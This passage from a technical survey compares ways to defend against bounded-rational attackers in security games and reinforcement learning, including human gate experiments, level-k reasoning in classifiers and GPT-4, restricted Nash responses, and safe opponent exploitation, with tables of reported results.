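They estimated these weights from the choices of 33 people in ten games. Under this formula, raising a gate's guard probability by 10 percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on it by 63%, whatever is at stake there. If attackers weighed expected points instead, the same increase would matter more at gates with larger stakes. The formula is crude, but its predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 of 100 new payoff settings, compared with 8 for the original logit model. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people use simple rules of thumb.

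The table counts the payoff settings in which one schedule did significantly better than the other.

| Model-based schedule | Compared with | Attackers | Model better | No clear difference | Model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points, $\lambda=0.55$ | Maximin | Online workers | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected points, $\lambda=0.55$ | DOBSS | Online workers | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected points, $\lambda=0.55$ | COBRA | Online workers | 5 | 2 | 0 |
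| Weighted sum | MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | DOBSS | Intelligence experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | MATCH | Online workers, 24 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | MATCH | Online workers, 24 gates | 11 | 10 | 1 |

These counts probably overstate the differences a defender would see in practice, since Nguyen, Yang and colleagues chose the 22 payoff settings partly because the competing schedules differed in them. MATCH also improved when they gave it the weighted sum and a tuned $\beta$, and the model-based schedule was then significantly better in only five settings and worse in three. Much of the model-based schedule's advantage came from a better description of what attackers prefer, which a robust method can use too.

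### Experts and larger games

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues used 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit as stand-ins for real attackers. These experts earned more expected points than the online workers in 34 of 44 games. Their estimated precision under the original logit model was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the workers. The experts were still far from perfectly rational. At a precision of 0.91, they would choose a gate only 2.5 times as often as one worth a point less.

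The weights estimated from online workers were less useful against these experts. When Nguyen, Yang and colleagues estimated new weights for the experts, the penalty mattered more relative to the reward and the guard probability mattered less. They could not test a schedule based on the new weights because they had limited access to experts.

In a game with 24 gates and 9 guards, weights estimated from the earlier, smaller game beat MATCH more often than they lost to it. New weights estimated from 388 choices in the larger game did better. Guard probability, reward and penalty kept the same order of importance in all three groups. A defender could therefore start with weights from a similar game and re-estimate them as attacks occur, though a real defender such as an airport may never observe as many as 388 attacks.

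### Human defenders against a learning attacker

In the October 2026 study by Aref and colleagues, people play the defender. In each of 40 rounds, the participant protects one of six nodes in a simulated cloud network and a deep Q-network attacker targets one. The attack succeeds if the two choices differ. The score is the share of the data, weighted by value, that stays safe.

Aref and colleagues put the human at level 1 and the bot at level 0 because they treat the human as "the more sophisticated player". They state that this is a modelling assumption and do not claim that participants played at level 1. The bot counts as level 0 only because it keeps no model of its opponent. Against a defender whose strategy stays fixed, a Q-learner approaches a best response, which is how the level-k model defines play above level 0.

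The automated defender in the study averages a forecast of the attacker into its value updates, and in the short games it re-estimates how likely each exploit is every five rounds. The forecast follows a logit rule with a precision of 1, which makes almost no mistakes if its values are accurate, because the attacker gains 20 more points from a node with one more unit of data. In longer simulations of 2,000 steps, this defender protected slightly more than a plain deep Q-network once the network had at least four nodes. The type of attacker, random or learning, made a bigger difference than the type of defender.

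For the human version, Aref and colleagues recruited 83 Mechanical Turk workers with jobs in software and IT, and analysed the 80 who finished all 40 rounds. All 80 saw the payoffs and the result of each round, and half also saw the automated defender's forecasts on the network diagram. The average scores were 0.853 without the forecasts and 0.859 with them (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.006 to 0.019). The study could reliably detect only effects at least about three times as large as the one observed. The workers chose which version to play, so the groups may have differed from the start.

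The average score is a poor measure of the participants' skill. If both sides picked nodes at random, five attacks in six would succeed and each successful attack would expose a sixth of the data on average, for a score of 0.861. The real attacker was harder to face than a random one because it became less random over the session, so the participants may have done better than guessing, though the average score doesn't show this.

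Participants were more likely than chance to repeat a successful choice and less likely to repeat a failed one. After a successful defence, they chose the same node again 27% of the time without forecasts and 36% with them. After a failure, they did so 8% and 13% of the time. A random choice would repeat the node 17% of the time. The automated defenders did not show this pattern. An attacker that noticed it could strike the node a participant had just defended unsuccessfully, and would succeed about nine times in ten.

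Aref and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains, but a simple habit of repeating what worked would also produce it. Either way, the participants were predictable in a way that neither a level nor a temperature describes. Human attackers may react similarly to their last result, though they were not tested in this study.

### Computing budget as a limit on depth

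People stop reasoning because it is hard. Chen, Dai and colleagues proposed a different limit for programs in a 2023 *Artificial Intelligence* paper on attackers who corrupt training data. A player's level is the highest order of gradient it can compute. A first-order gradient measures how the classifier's error changes when an input or parameter changes slightly, and a second-order gradient measures how that rate of change changes. A level-$k$ player uses gradients up to order $k$ and treats higher ones as zero.

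A level-0 player sees no gradients, concludes that its actions have no effect, and does nothing. A level-1 player treats the error as a straight-line function of the input and pushes the input as far as allowed in the steepest direction. The opponent's change shifts the line's height but not its slope, so the level-1 player's choice does not depend on what it assumes about level 0. This avoids the weakness of the usual level-k chain, where a wrong assumption about level 0 can affect every higher level.

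A level-2 player also takes curvature into account. In a small regression example, when a training step overshot the best parameters, the level-2 attacker pushed the model further from them, but the level-1 attacker failed to.

The cost of computing a gradient grows exponentially with its order, so a limited budget means a limited level. Chen, Dai and colleagues approximated the higher levels with repeated small steps and measured a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after both sides had altered its training data:

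| Attacker's level | Defender at level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 51.1% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 55.3% |

Moving the defender from level 0 to level 1 raised accuracy by 28 points, averaged over all attackers. Moving it from level 3 to level 4 added about one point and took considerably more computing time. If other problems behave like this, a defender loses little by stopping after a few levels, even if the attacker continues to higher ones.

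The gradient rule combines two abilities, anticipating the opponent and computing an accurate reply. A budget puts no useful limit on depth when anticipation takes little computation, as in the two-target game, where each level takes one comparison. In reinforcement learning, the natural equivalent of a gradient order is a training run, because each level of the hierarchy needs one. But an attacker who can practise against the finished defender needs only one run to learn a best response, however many levels the defender trained. A budget therefore limits an attacker's depth only if the attacker must work out the defence without access to it.

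### Language models in guessing games

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the depth of reasoning of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by having it play a version of the guessing game in which five players each name a number from 1 to 100 and the closest to 0.8 times the average wins. They converted the average first guess into a depth $d$ by solving $50\times0.8^d=\text{guess}$. For human groups, who had played for two thirds of the average, they replaced 0.8 with 2/3.

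| Players | Average first guess | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| People in a laboratory | 35.1 | 0.87 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.1 | 1.91 |
| Theorists | 17.2 | 2.63 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 47.3 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 37.8 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, recursive prompting, two levels | 38.4 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4, recursive prompting, three levels | 32.8 | 1.89 |

Zhang, Mao and colleagues propose recursive prompting, which starts a separate session with the model to predict each opponent's move and then asks for a reply to those predictions. At three levels, each prediction is itself based on further predictions. With five players, the procedure as written needs 5 model calls for a two-level decision and 21 for a three-level one.

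Two-level prompting produced no deeper a first guess than asking for step-by-step reasoning, but it won more rounds. It won 82% of rounds against four GPT-4 opponents without special prompting, compared with 67% for step-by-step reasoning. Adding a third level lowered the win rate against these opponents to 77%, but raised it from 52% to 60% against opponents with two-level prompting. Zhang, Mao and colleagues conclude that thinking one level further than the opponent helps and that two levels further may be too many. This is consistent with the friend-or-foe game, where overestimating an opponent also did harm. But each figure covers only about 100 rounds, and both changes from adding the third level are close to what chance alone would produce.

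The levels assigned to GPT-4 also differ from those of the level-k model. A player that best-responds to any opponent strategy will defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. However, two level-1 copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten games, while two level-3 copies defected in all ten. "Level 1" here means that the model was not prompted to think about its opponent, which is closer to level 0 in the usual sense.

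How deeply a language model reasons depends heavily on its instructions. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, did better with recursive prompting than GPT-4 did without it. GPT-3.5 had an average win rate of 29% in the guessing game, compared with 18% for GPT-4, and survived 7.8 of 10 rounds in an auction game, compared with 6.9. An attacker can therefore change a model's reasoning depth by rewriting the prompt, though newer models may reason deeply without special prompting.

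### Carrying an estimate to another game

The precision estimates from the gate experiments lie between 0.55 and 0.91, but all these games had the same format and payoffs between −10 and 10. A precision, like a temperature, does not carry over to a different reward scale. The weights for guard probability, reward and penalty also depend on the units, and Nguyen, Yang and colleagues had to re-estimate them when they tripled the number of gates.

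Camerer and colleagues estimated that people take an average of about 1 to 2 steps of reasoning in many games, so a cognitive hierarchy fitted to one population may give reasonable weights for the reasoning levels of similar people in a new game. However, an individual's level in one game is a poor predictor of their level in another, as Burchardi and Penczynski found with guessing and hide-and-seek games. A defender that faces many attackers can therefore start from an average estimated elsewhere, but a defender that faces one attacker has to learn from that attacker's moves.

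For programs, even the average reasoning level is unreliable. The GPT-4 estimates ranged from 0.25 to 1.89 within a single game, depending on the prompt, and an operator can choose any of those prompts. The levels in the training-data study come from a setting where looking further ahead requires higher-order gradients. A defender can't use either kind of estimate to decide what level to assume for a program that attacks a trained reinforcement learning agent.

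## Comparison with worst-case and other robust methods

A defender that plans for a limited adversary gives up the minimax guarantee in return for a better score against the attackers it expects. The argument for this exchange has three premises:

1. Real attackers fall short of optimal play.
2. The defender can predict how they fall short.
3. The gain from exploiting their mistakes is larger than the risk of being wrong about them.

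### Objections and replies

The evidence that attackers play suboptimally comes mostly from one-off choices, such as the gate experiments, in which about two thirds of participants missed the best gate. Attackers can adapt over repeated attempts, as a poacher does by coming back the next night, and anyone with a copy of a trained defender can train against it without reasoning about levels. Many attackers, however, have neither repeated attempts nor a copy. Whether an attacker plays well therefore depends at least as much on access and practice as on depth of reasoning, and a defender often knows more about an attacker's access than about their reasoning.

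Prediction is harder to defend. The modeller has to make up the level-0 policy, and a different choice of policy can reverse the defender's decision. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, also calls the effectiveness of opponent modelling to date "quite limited" in games with private information, such as poker. Supporters can answer that the defender has to predict only what attackers do, and can replace the made-up level 0 with counts of past attacks. A rough forecast may be enough. In the two-target game, guarding A is right whenever A receives more than 20% of the strikes, so forecasts of 35% and 90% lead to the same action. This reply is weaker for longer games, where every state has its own threshold and the defender has fewer observations of each.

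Attackers can study a published defence. Publication does not weaken a minimax policy's guarantee, which already assumes that the adversary knows the policy. A best response to a model of a boundedly rational adversary has no such guarantee, and an attacker who has read it can choose attacks the model left out. The defender can limit this risk by restricting how far it departs from minimax play, and it can calculate beforehand how confident it must be in the model for a departure to improve its expected return.

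### What the other robust methods assume

Minimax and max-min training assume only limits on what the adversary can do, such as the largest force it can apply. If the solution is exact, the defender's average return never falls below the minimax value, whatever the adversary does within those limits. With neural networks, the evidence of robustness is usually the defender's score against the strongest adversary researchers could train.

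Regularisation methods assume that the attacker alters observations within a small radius. They add a penalty to the training objective for actions that change between similar observations. Some use certified bounds, which limit how much a network's output can change within the radius. If the chosen action's lowest possible value is above every other action's highest possible value, no permitted alteration can change the choice. This certificate covers only the decision at one observation. Belaire and colleagues object to the approach because it does not limit the damage once an attack changes an action. In their highway test, attacks rarely changed the regularised policy's actions, but its score still fell sharply.

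Robust Markov decision processes drop the attacker and treat the environment as the opponent. The defender knows only that the true transition probabilities for each state and action lie in some set $\mathcal U(s,a)$, and it plans for the worst member:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

This recursion assumes rectangularity, meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. An exact solution guarantees at least the computed value in every environment in the set. The set can be much more pessimistic than it looks. Suppose it allows 1% of the probability to move from the best next state to the worst. Each step then lowers the value by at most 1% of the spread between the highest and lowest values, but at a discount of 0.99 these losses can add up to almost the whole spread.

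In a distributionally robust version, the defender has an estimated distribution over environments or opponents and prepares for the worst distribution close to it. The threshold that Aggarwal and How place on their estimated probabilities is one way to define "close". A larger set of distributions extends the guarantee to more possibilities but lowers the guaranteed value.

Training against a population assumes that the real attacker resembles some member of it. Only special cases, such as double oracle run to completion, offer a stronger guarantee. The tests on the Hopper robot showed that a defender trained against one strong attacker can do badly even under random alterations. This kind of training also takes longer, because both sides have to learn. Belaire and colleagues report that it took 2 million frames on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, while RAD-PPO, which trains without an attacker,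 took less than 40% as many.

Defences that adapt during deployment need enough rounds to learn from, and early failures must be tolerable. Some have regret bounds that hold however the mix of attackers changes, like the $\sqrt T$ bound of Chen and colleagues for security games, which assumes that every attacker best-responds to the defender's probabilities. Such bounds guarantee little in the first few rounds. Adapting can also create new weaknesses. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* points out that an agent that changes its behaviour to exploit one opponent may overfit to it and become easier to exploit.

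### How sure the defender has to be

The two-target game shows how to compare an adversary model with the worst case. The defender loses 4 if the adversary strikes an unguarded A and 1 if it strikes an unguarded B, so the minimax policy guards A 80% of the time. Suppose the defender believes that with probability $w$ it faces an adversary who picks a target at random, and otherwise a worst-case adversary who knows the defender's policy.

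Let $p$ be the probability of guarding A. The random attacker costs the defender $2-1.5p$ on average. For $p$ of at least 0.8, the worst-case attacker strikes B and costs $p$. The expected loss is

$$w(2-1.5p)+(1-w)\,p \;=\; 2w+(1-2.5w)\,p$$

If $w$ is below 0.4, the loss grows as $p$ rises above 80%, so the defender stays at 80%. Going lower would raise the loss to both attackers. If $w$ is above 0.4, the loss falls as $p$ rises, so the defender should always guard A. It then loses 0.5 to the random attacker, 0.3 less than under minimax, and 1 to the worst-case attacker, 0.2 more than under minimax.

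The defender doesn't change strategy below $w=0.4$ because the worst-case attacker compensates for the random one. At $w=0.3$, the random attacker's strikes at A make up 15% of all strikes. The worst-case attacker needs to strike A only about 7% of the time to bring the total to 20%, at which guarding A and guarding B are equally good. At $w=0.4$, the random attacker supplies the full 20% alone, and above that the worst-case attacker can no longer compensate.

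The same calculation gives a threshold for any model of the attacker:

| Model of the attacker | Share of strikes at A | Best response | Gain over minimax if the model is right | Extra loss to a worst-case attacker | Departing pays if $w$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100% | Guard A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Random | 50% | Guard A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Poisson population, mean 2 | 34% | Guard A | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
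| Level 2 | 0% | Guard B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.80 |

The predicted gain is the same for the level-1 and level-2 models, but acting on the level-2 model requires four times as much confidence. Acting on the realistic-looking population model requires more confidence than acting on the random-attacker model because the potential gain is so small. Publishing the defence lowers $w$ because more attackers will then have studied it.

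### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, turned this kind of belief into a general method. They modify the game so that the opponent must follow a given model $\hat\nu$ of its behavior with probability $w$ and may play as it likes otherwise. The defender's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game is a restricted Nash response. It is a minimax policy when $w=0$ and a best response to the model when $w=1$.

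The method differs from averaging the model with equilibrium play because the free part of the opponent must respond to the defender's actual policy. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) explain in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that a rational opponent who knows the defender is trying to exploit someone will not play the equilibrium of the original game. In the two-target game, the equilibrium attacker strikes A 20% of the time. Giving a random attacker any weight in the average raises this above 20%, so a defender who best-responds to the average would always guard A, even at $w=0.01$.

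Johanson and colleagues proved that the method wastes none of the risk it takes. Let $v$ be the minimax value, and let the restricted response $\mu_w$ have a worst-case return of $v-\epsilon$. Then no policy with a worst case at least as good earns more against the model. The argument is short:

1. The free part of the opponent does as much damage to $\mu_w$ as possible, so $\mu_w$ earns $wJ(\mu_w,\hat\nu)+(1-w)(v-\epsilon)$.
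2. Any rival $\mu'$ with a worst case of at least $v-\epsilon$ earns at least $wJ(\mu',\hat\nu)+(1-w)(v-\epsilon)$ against the same opponent.
3. $\mu_w$ is a best response to that opponent, so it earns at least as much as $\mu'$. Cancelling the equal terms leaves $J(\mu_w,\hat\nu)\ge J(\mu',\hat\nu)$.

Varying $w$ therefore gives the best available trade-offs between exploiting the model and staying safe. In a small game, the policy can change in large steps. In the two-target game, the defender jumps from guarding A 80% of the time to always guarding it as $w$ passes 0.4. A defender that wants to risk only 0.1 can guard A 90% of the time, which is one of the many policies that tie at exactly $w = 0.4$.

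They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with about $9\times10^{17}$ states, which they shrank by treating similar hands as identical. From records of another program's play, typically 5 million hands, they built a model of it and computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response, choosing $w$ to keep the worst-case loss near 100. The unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. Each cell below gives the winnings against the modelled program, then the average against seven other programs, calculated from the published results:

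| Program modelled | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |
| A80 | 1048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| A60 | 2170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |

The best responses lose heavily to programs they were not built for. The restricted responses keep part of the gain against the modelled opponent and still win on average against the others. But the near-equilibrium program does better against those others in every case, so a restricted response is worth using only if the modelled opponent is likely enough to appear. For PsOpti4, the restricted response does better than the near-equilibrium program once the chance of meeting PsOpti4 exceeds about 31%, if the opponent is otherwise one of the seven at random. For the full best response, the threshold is about 69%.

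Johanson and colleagues also built two libraries of responses to the same four programs, one of restricted responses and one of best responses. During matches of 1,000 hands, a standard learning rule chose among the responses in each library. Against two programs outside the training set, the library of restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, while the library of best responses did poorly. The level-k libraries in recent pursuit studies consist of best responses, so replacing these with restricted responses might help against evaders outside the hierarchy.

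### Checking the strategy instead of the model

Later work refined how much the defender should trust the opponent model. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling) gave each of the opponent's decisions its own weight, so that the defender can rely on the model more where it has more data. Milec and colleagues extended the approach to games too large to solve in advance. Earlier methods looked a few moves ahead and assumed perfect play after that, so they missed any mistakes the opponent made later. In poker and battleship, continuing the opponent model past that limit more than doubled the winnings against opponents who make such late mistakes.

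In July 2026, Li and Huang, in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, let the data set the weight. Their agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and repeats four steps:

1. Count the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation, and flag an action only when its frequency is reliably more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
2. Build a model with the smallest deviations that fit the flagged data.
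3. Compute restricted responses to this model at several weights.
4. Calculate each candidate's exact worst-case loss, and use only a candidate whose loss is within a fixed budget.

The worst-case calculation in the last step doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected loss per hand past the budget.

Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, the method gained 6.2 times as much as an all-or-nothing rule that waits for strong evidence before exploiting an opponent. Another rule, which used the same opponent model and the same weight but played the full best response on some hands and the equilibrium on the rest, had a worst-case loss of 2.04 per hand, nearly 14 times the budget of 0.15. The method's restricted response hedges within every hand, so it avoids the extreme losses that the full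 best response adds to such a mixture.

The method needs a lot of evidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes a fixed number of observations, an agent needs to observe a situation about 350 times to confirm, with a margin of 10 percentage points, that an opponent takes an action there 20 points too often. Bounds that hold throughout a match generally need more observations, and a match of 800 hands spreads its observations over all 12 situations. In a larger version of Leduc, the agent confirmed few deviations in short matches and more in longer ones. The budget also renews with each hand, so an opponent who found the worst reply could make the agent lose 0.15 per hand, or 120 over the match.

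The need for an exact calculation also limits where the method works. In a large reinforcement learning task, the defender can only train an adversary and measure the damage it does, and a poorly trained adversary will make the defence look safer than it is.

### Risking only what the opponent has lost

A defender may want to exploit its opponent without falling below the minimax value over the whole match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). It is possible when the opponent gives "gifts", which are moves that do worse than a best response against one of the defender's equilibrium strategies. The defender tracks its total gain from these gifts and risks at most that amount. One of Ganzfried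 and Sandholm's algorithms plays an equilibrium strategy until the total covers the worst-case loss of a full best response to the opponent model, then switches to that best response.

The two-target game has no gifts. The minimax defender loses exactly 0.8 whichever target is struck, so the attacker cannot make a mistake against it, and a defender who follows this rule must always play minimax. Suppose we add a third target, C, and the defender loses 0.5 if it is struck unguarded. The minimax policy stays the same and never guards C, so a strike at C is a gift of 0.3, because the defender loses 0.5 instead of 0.8. Always guarding A risks an extra loss of 0.2, so the defender can now do so for one round. If the attacker strikes B in that round, the credit falls to 0.1, which lets the defender guard A with a probability of at most 90% in the next.

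McCracken and Bowling's earlier algorithm, which Jeary and Turrini also describe, lets the defender depart from minimax play before the adversary has given anything away. In each round, the defender may risk a small allowance, which shrinks over time, plus any winnings above the minimax value. With an allowance of $0.2/t$ in round $t$, the two-target defender can guard A for certain in the first round. If the adversary strikes A, the defender does 0.8 better than minimax and can guard A for certain in four more rounds. The allowances add up to only about 1.5 over 1,000 rounds, so an adversary who feigns weakness can take back what it gave away plus at most that amount. The defender that weighed several models had no such limit, and a deceptive adversary made it lose twice the minimax loss in every round. The guarantee of minimax performance holds only in the long run, since the defender can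 lose the allowances in any finite match.

These methods assume that the defender knows the value of the game and has an exact equilibrium strategy, which is unrealistic in large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety relative to the worst-case payoff of the defender's starting strategy. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the traditional standard of safety is too strict, because in a large game even a strategy that is not designed to exploit anyone is itself exploitable. A defender that starts from a neural network trained by RARL or a similar method would need a similarly relaxed standard and a reliable estimate of the network's worst-case payoff.

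Most of this work concerns card games and matrix games. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* is closer to reinforcement learning because it also covers games with changing states and a fixed number of stages. Its method keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's true strategy, and its average payoff stays above the minimax value, both with high probability. For games that are not zero-sum, like the power-grid game, Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* combines a similar confidence weight with an explicit limit on acceptable loss.

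### Planning for a rational attacker, with a margin

A defender can also assume a fully rational attacker and make sure small mistakes by that attacker do little harm. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who plants decoys, such as fake hosts in a computer network. The attacker solves an MDP and cannot tell decoys from real targets. Each real target is worth 1 to the attacker, and the defender divides up to 4 points of apparent value among the decoys. The defender's payoff is the discounted probability that the attacker ends up at a decoy.

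Several ways of dividing the points may be equally good against a rational attacker, but some leave him almost indifferent between a decoy and a real target, so a small mistake or a different way of breaking ties sends him to the real one. (The minimax policy in the two-target game also leaves the attacker indifferent, but there both choices harm the defender equally.) Wu, Ma and colleagues choose the division with the largest margin, where margin is how much the decoy values can change before the attacker's best policy changes.

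They then tested it against attackers with noise, modelled by an entropy bonus with temperature $\tau$. At a temperature of 0.01, the maximum-margin design earned 0.429, 0.489 and 0.655 in three environments, compared with 0.433, 0.495 and 0.655 against a rational attacker. An optimal design without the margin earned 0.335, 0.484 and 0.446. At this noise level, a defender who knew the temperature could have gained almost nothing more. At a temperature of 0.1 the picture changes:

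| Environment | Best design for this temperature | Maximum-margin design | Optimal design without a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.194 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Attack graph | 0.620 | 0.583 | 0.407 |

On the larger grid, planning for a rational attacker loses nearly all the value. The way the noise enters the model may explain this. An attacker with an entropy bonus gains up to 0.14 per step from moving at random among four actions. At a discount of 0.95, for example, moving at random forever would be worth about 2.8, more than either decoy in the maximum-margin design (1.8 and 2.2), so such an attacker would avoid finishing the game. A real attacker who makes mistakes has no reason to do that, so the loss may be due more to the entropy model than to noise in the attacker's behavior.

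Wu, Ma and colleagues also prove a bound. The defender keeps at least a fraction

$$1-\frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b\,(1-\gamma)}$$

of its payoff, where $b$ is the attacker's loss from choosing his second-best deterministic policy. With four actions, a temperature of 0.01 and a discount of 0.95, the bound is informative only if $b$ exceeds 0.55, more than half the value of a real target. The experiments did much better than the bound in most cases.

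### Recent tests

Studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to comparing bounded and worst-case training but do not make that comparison. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues and the UACER study both tested QARL's noisy adversary against RARL's, and they give opposite impressions of how much the noise helps. But QARL and RARL both aim to train a defender for the worst case, and QARL uses the noise only during training. Gonzales and colleagues compared noisy players with Nash players in cooperative games, where nobody was trying to do harm. Kalanther and colleagues compared ways of choosing among level-k responses. Li and Huang measured exploitation against an equilibrium baseline, but in card games small enough to solve.

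None of these studies trains a level-k defender and a minimax defender on the same control or driving task and tests both against attackers who fit the level-k model and attackers who don't. The 2024 comparison of RAD-CHT with worst-case methods changed both the objective and the adversary, so it cannot isolate the effect of the adversary model. The best direct evidence that a defence based on a bounded-rationality model can beat a maximin defence still comes from the 2013 gate experiments with human attackers, in which the maximin schedule ignored the attackers' payoffs.

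### When each approach is the better choice

Worst-case training is appropriate when attackers can practise against the finished system or when a single failure is unacceptable. It is also the natural default when there is no record of past attacks on which to base $w$. If the threat is limited to small changes in observations, regularisation with certified bounds takes less computation, but the designer should also test what happens after an attack succeeds. Robust MDPs suit uncertainty about the environment itself, such as friction or mass, where no adversary chooses the worst case and the uncertainty set can be kept small.

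A best response to a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model makes sense when many different attackers each get a few attempts, the defender has data on similar attackers, and a wrong guess about the attacker would lose little compared with what a right one would gain. The last condition holds for the level-1 response in the two-target game but not for the level-3 response. When attackers can see the defence but choose carelessly, as in the gate experiments, a noise model fits better than a model of reasoning depth. If the noise is slight, a worst-case plan with a margin may do just as well, and it doesn't require estimating the temperature.

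Adaptive defences need many rounds and failures that do little damage. Restricted Nash response is the better choice when the defender has a useful model of the attacker but doubts it, and can calculate or at least closely estimate its own worst-case loss. Safe exploitation requires more, because the game must allow the attacker moves that are clear mistakes against the minimax policy. In such games, the defender can profit from a weak attacker and still keep the minimax guarantee.
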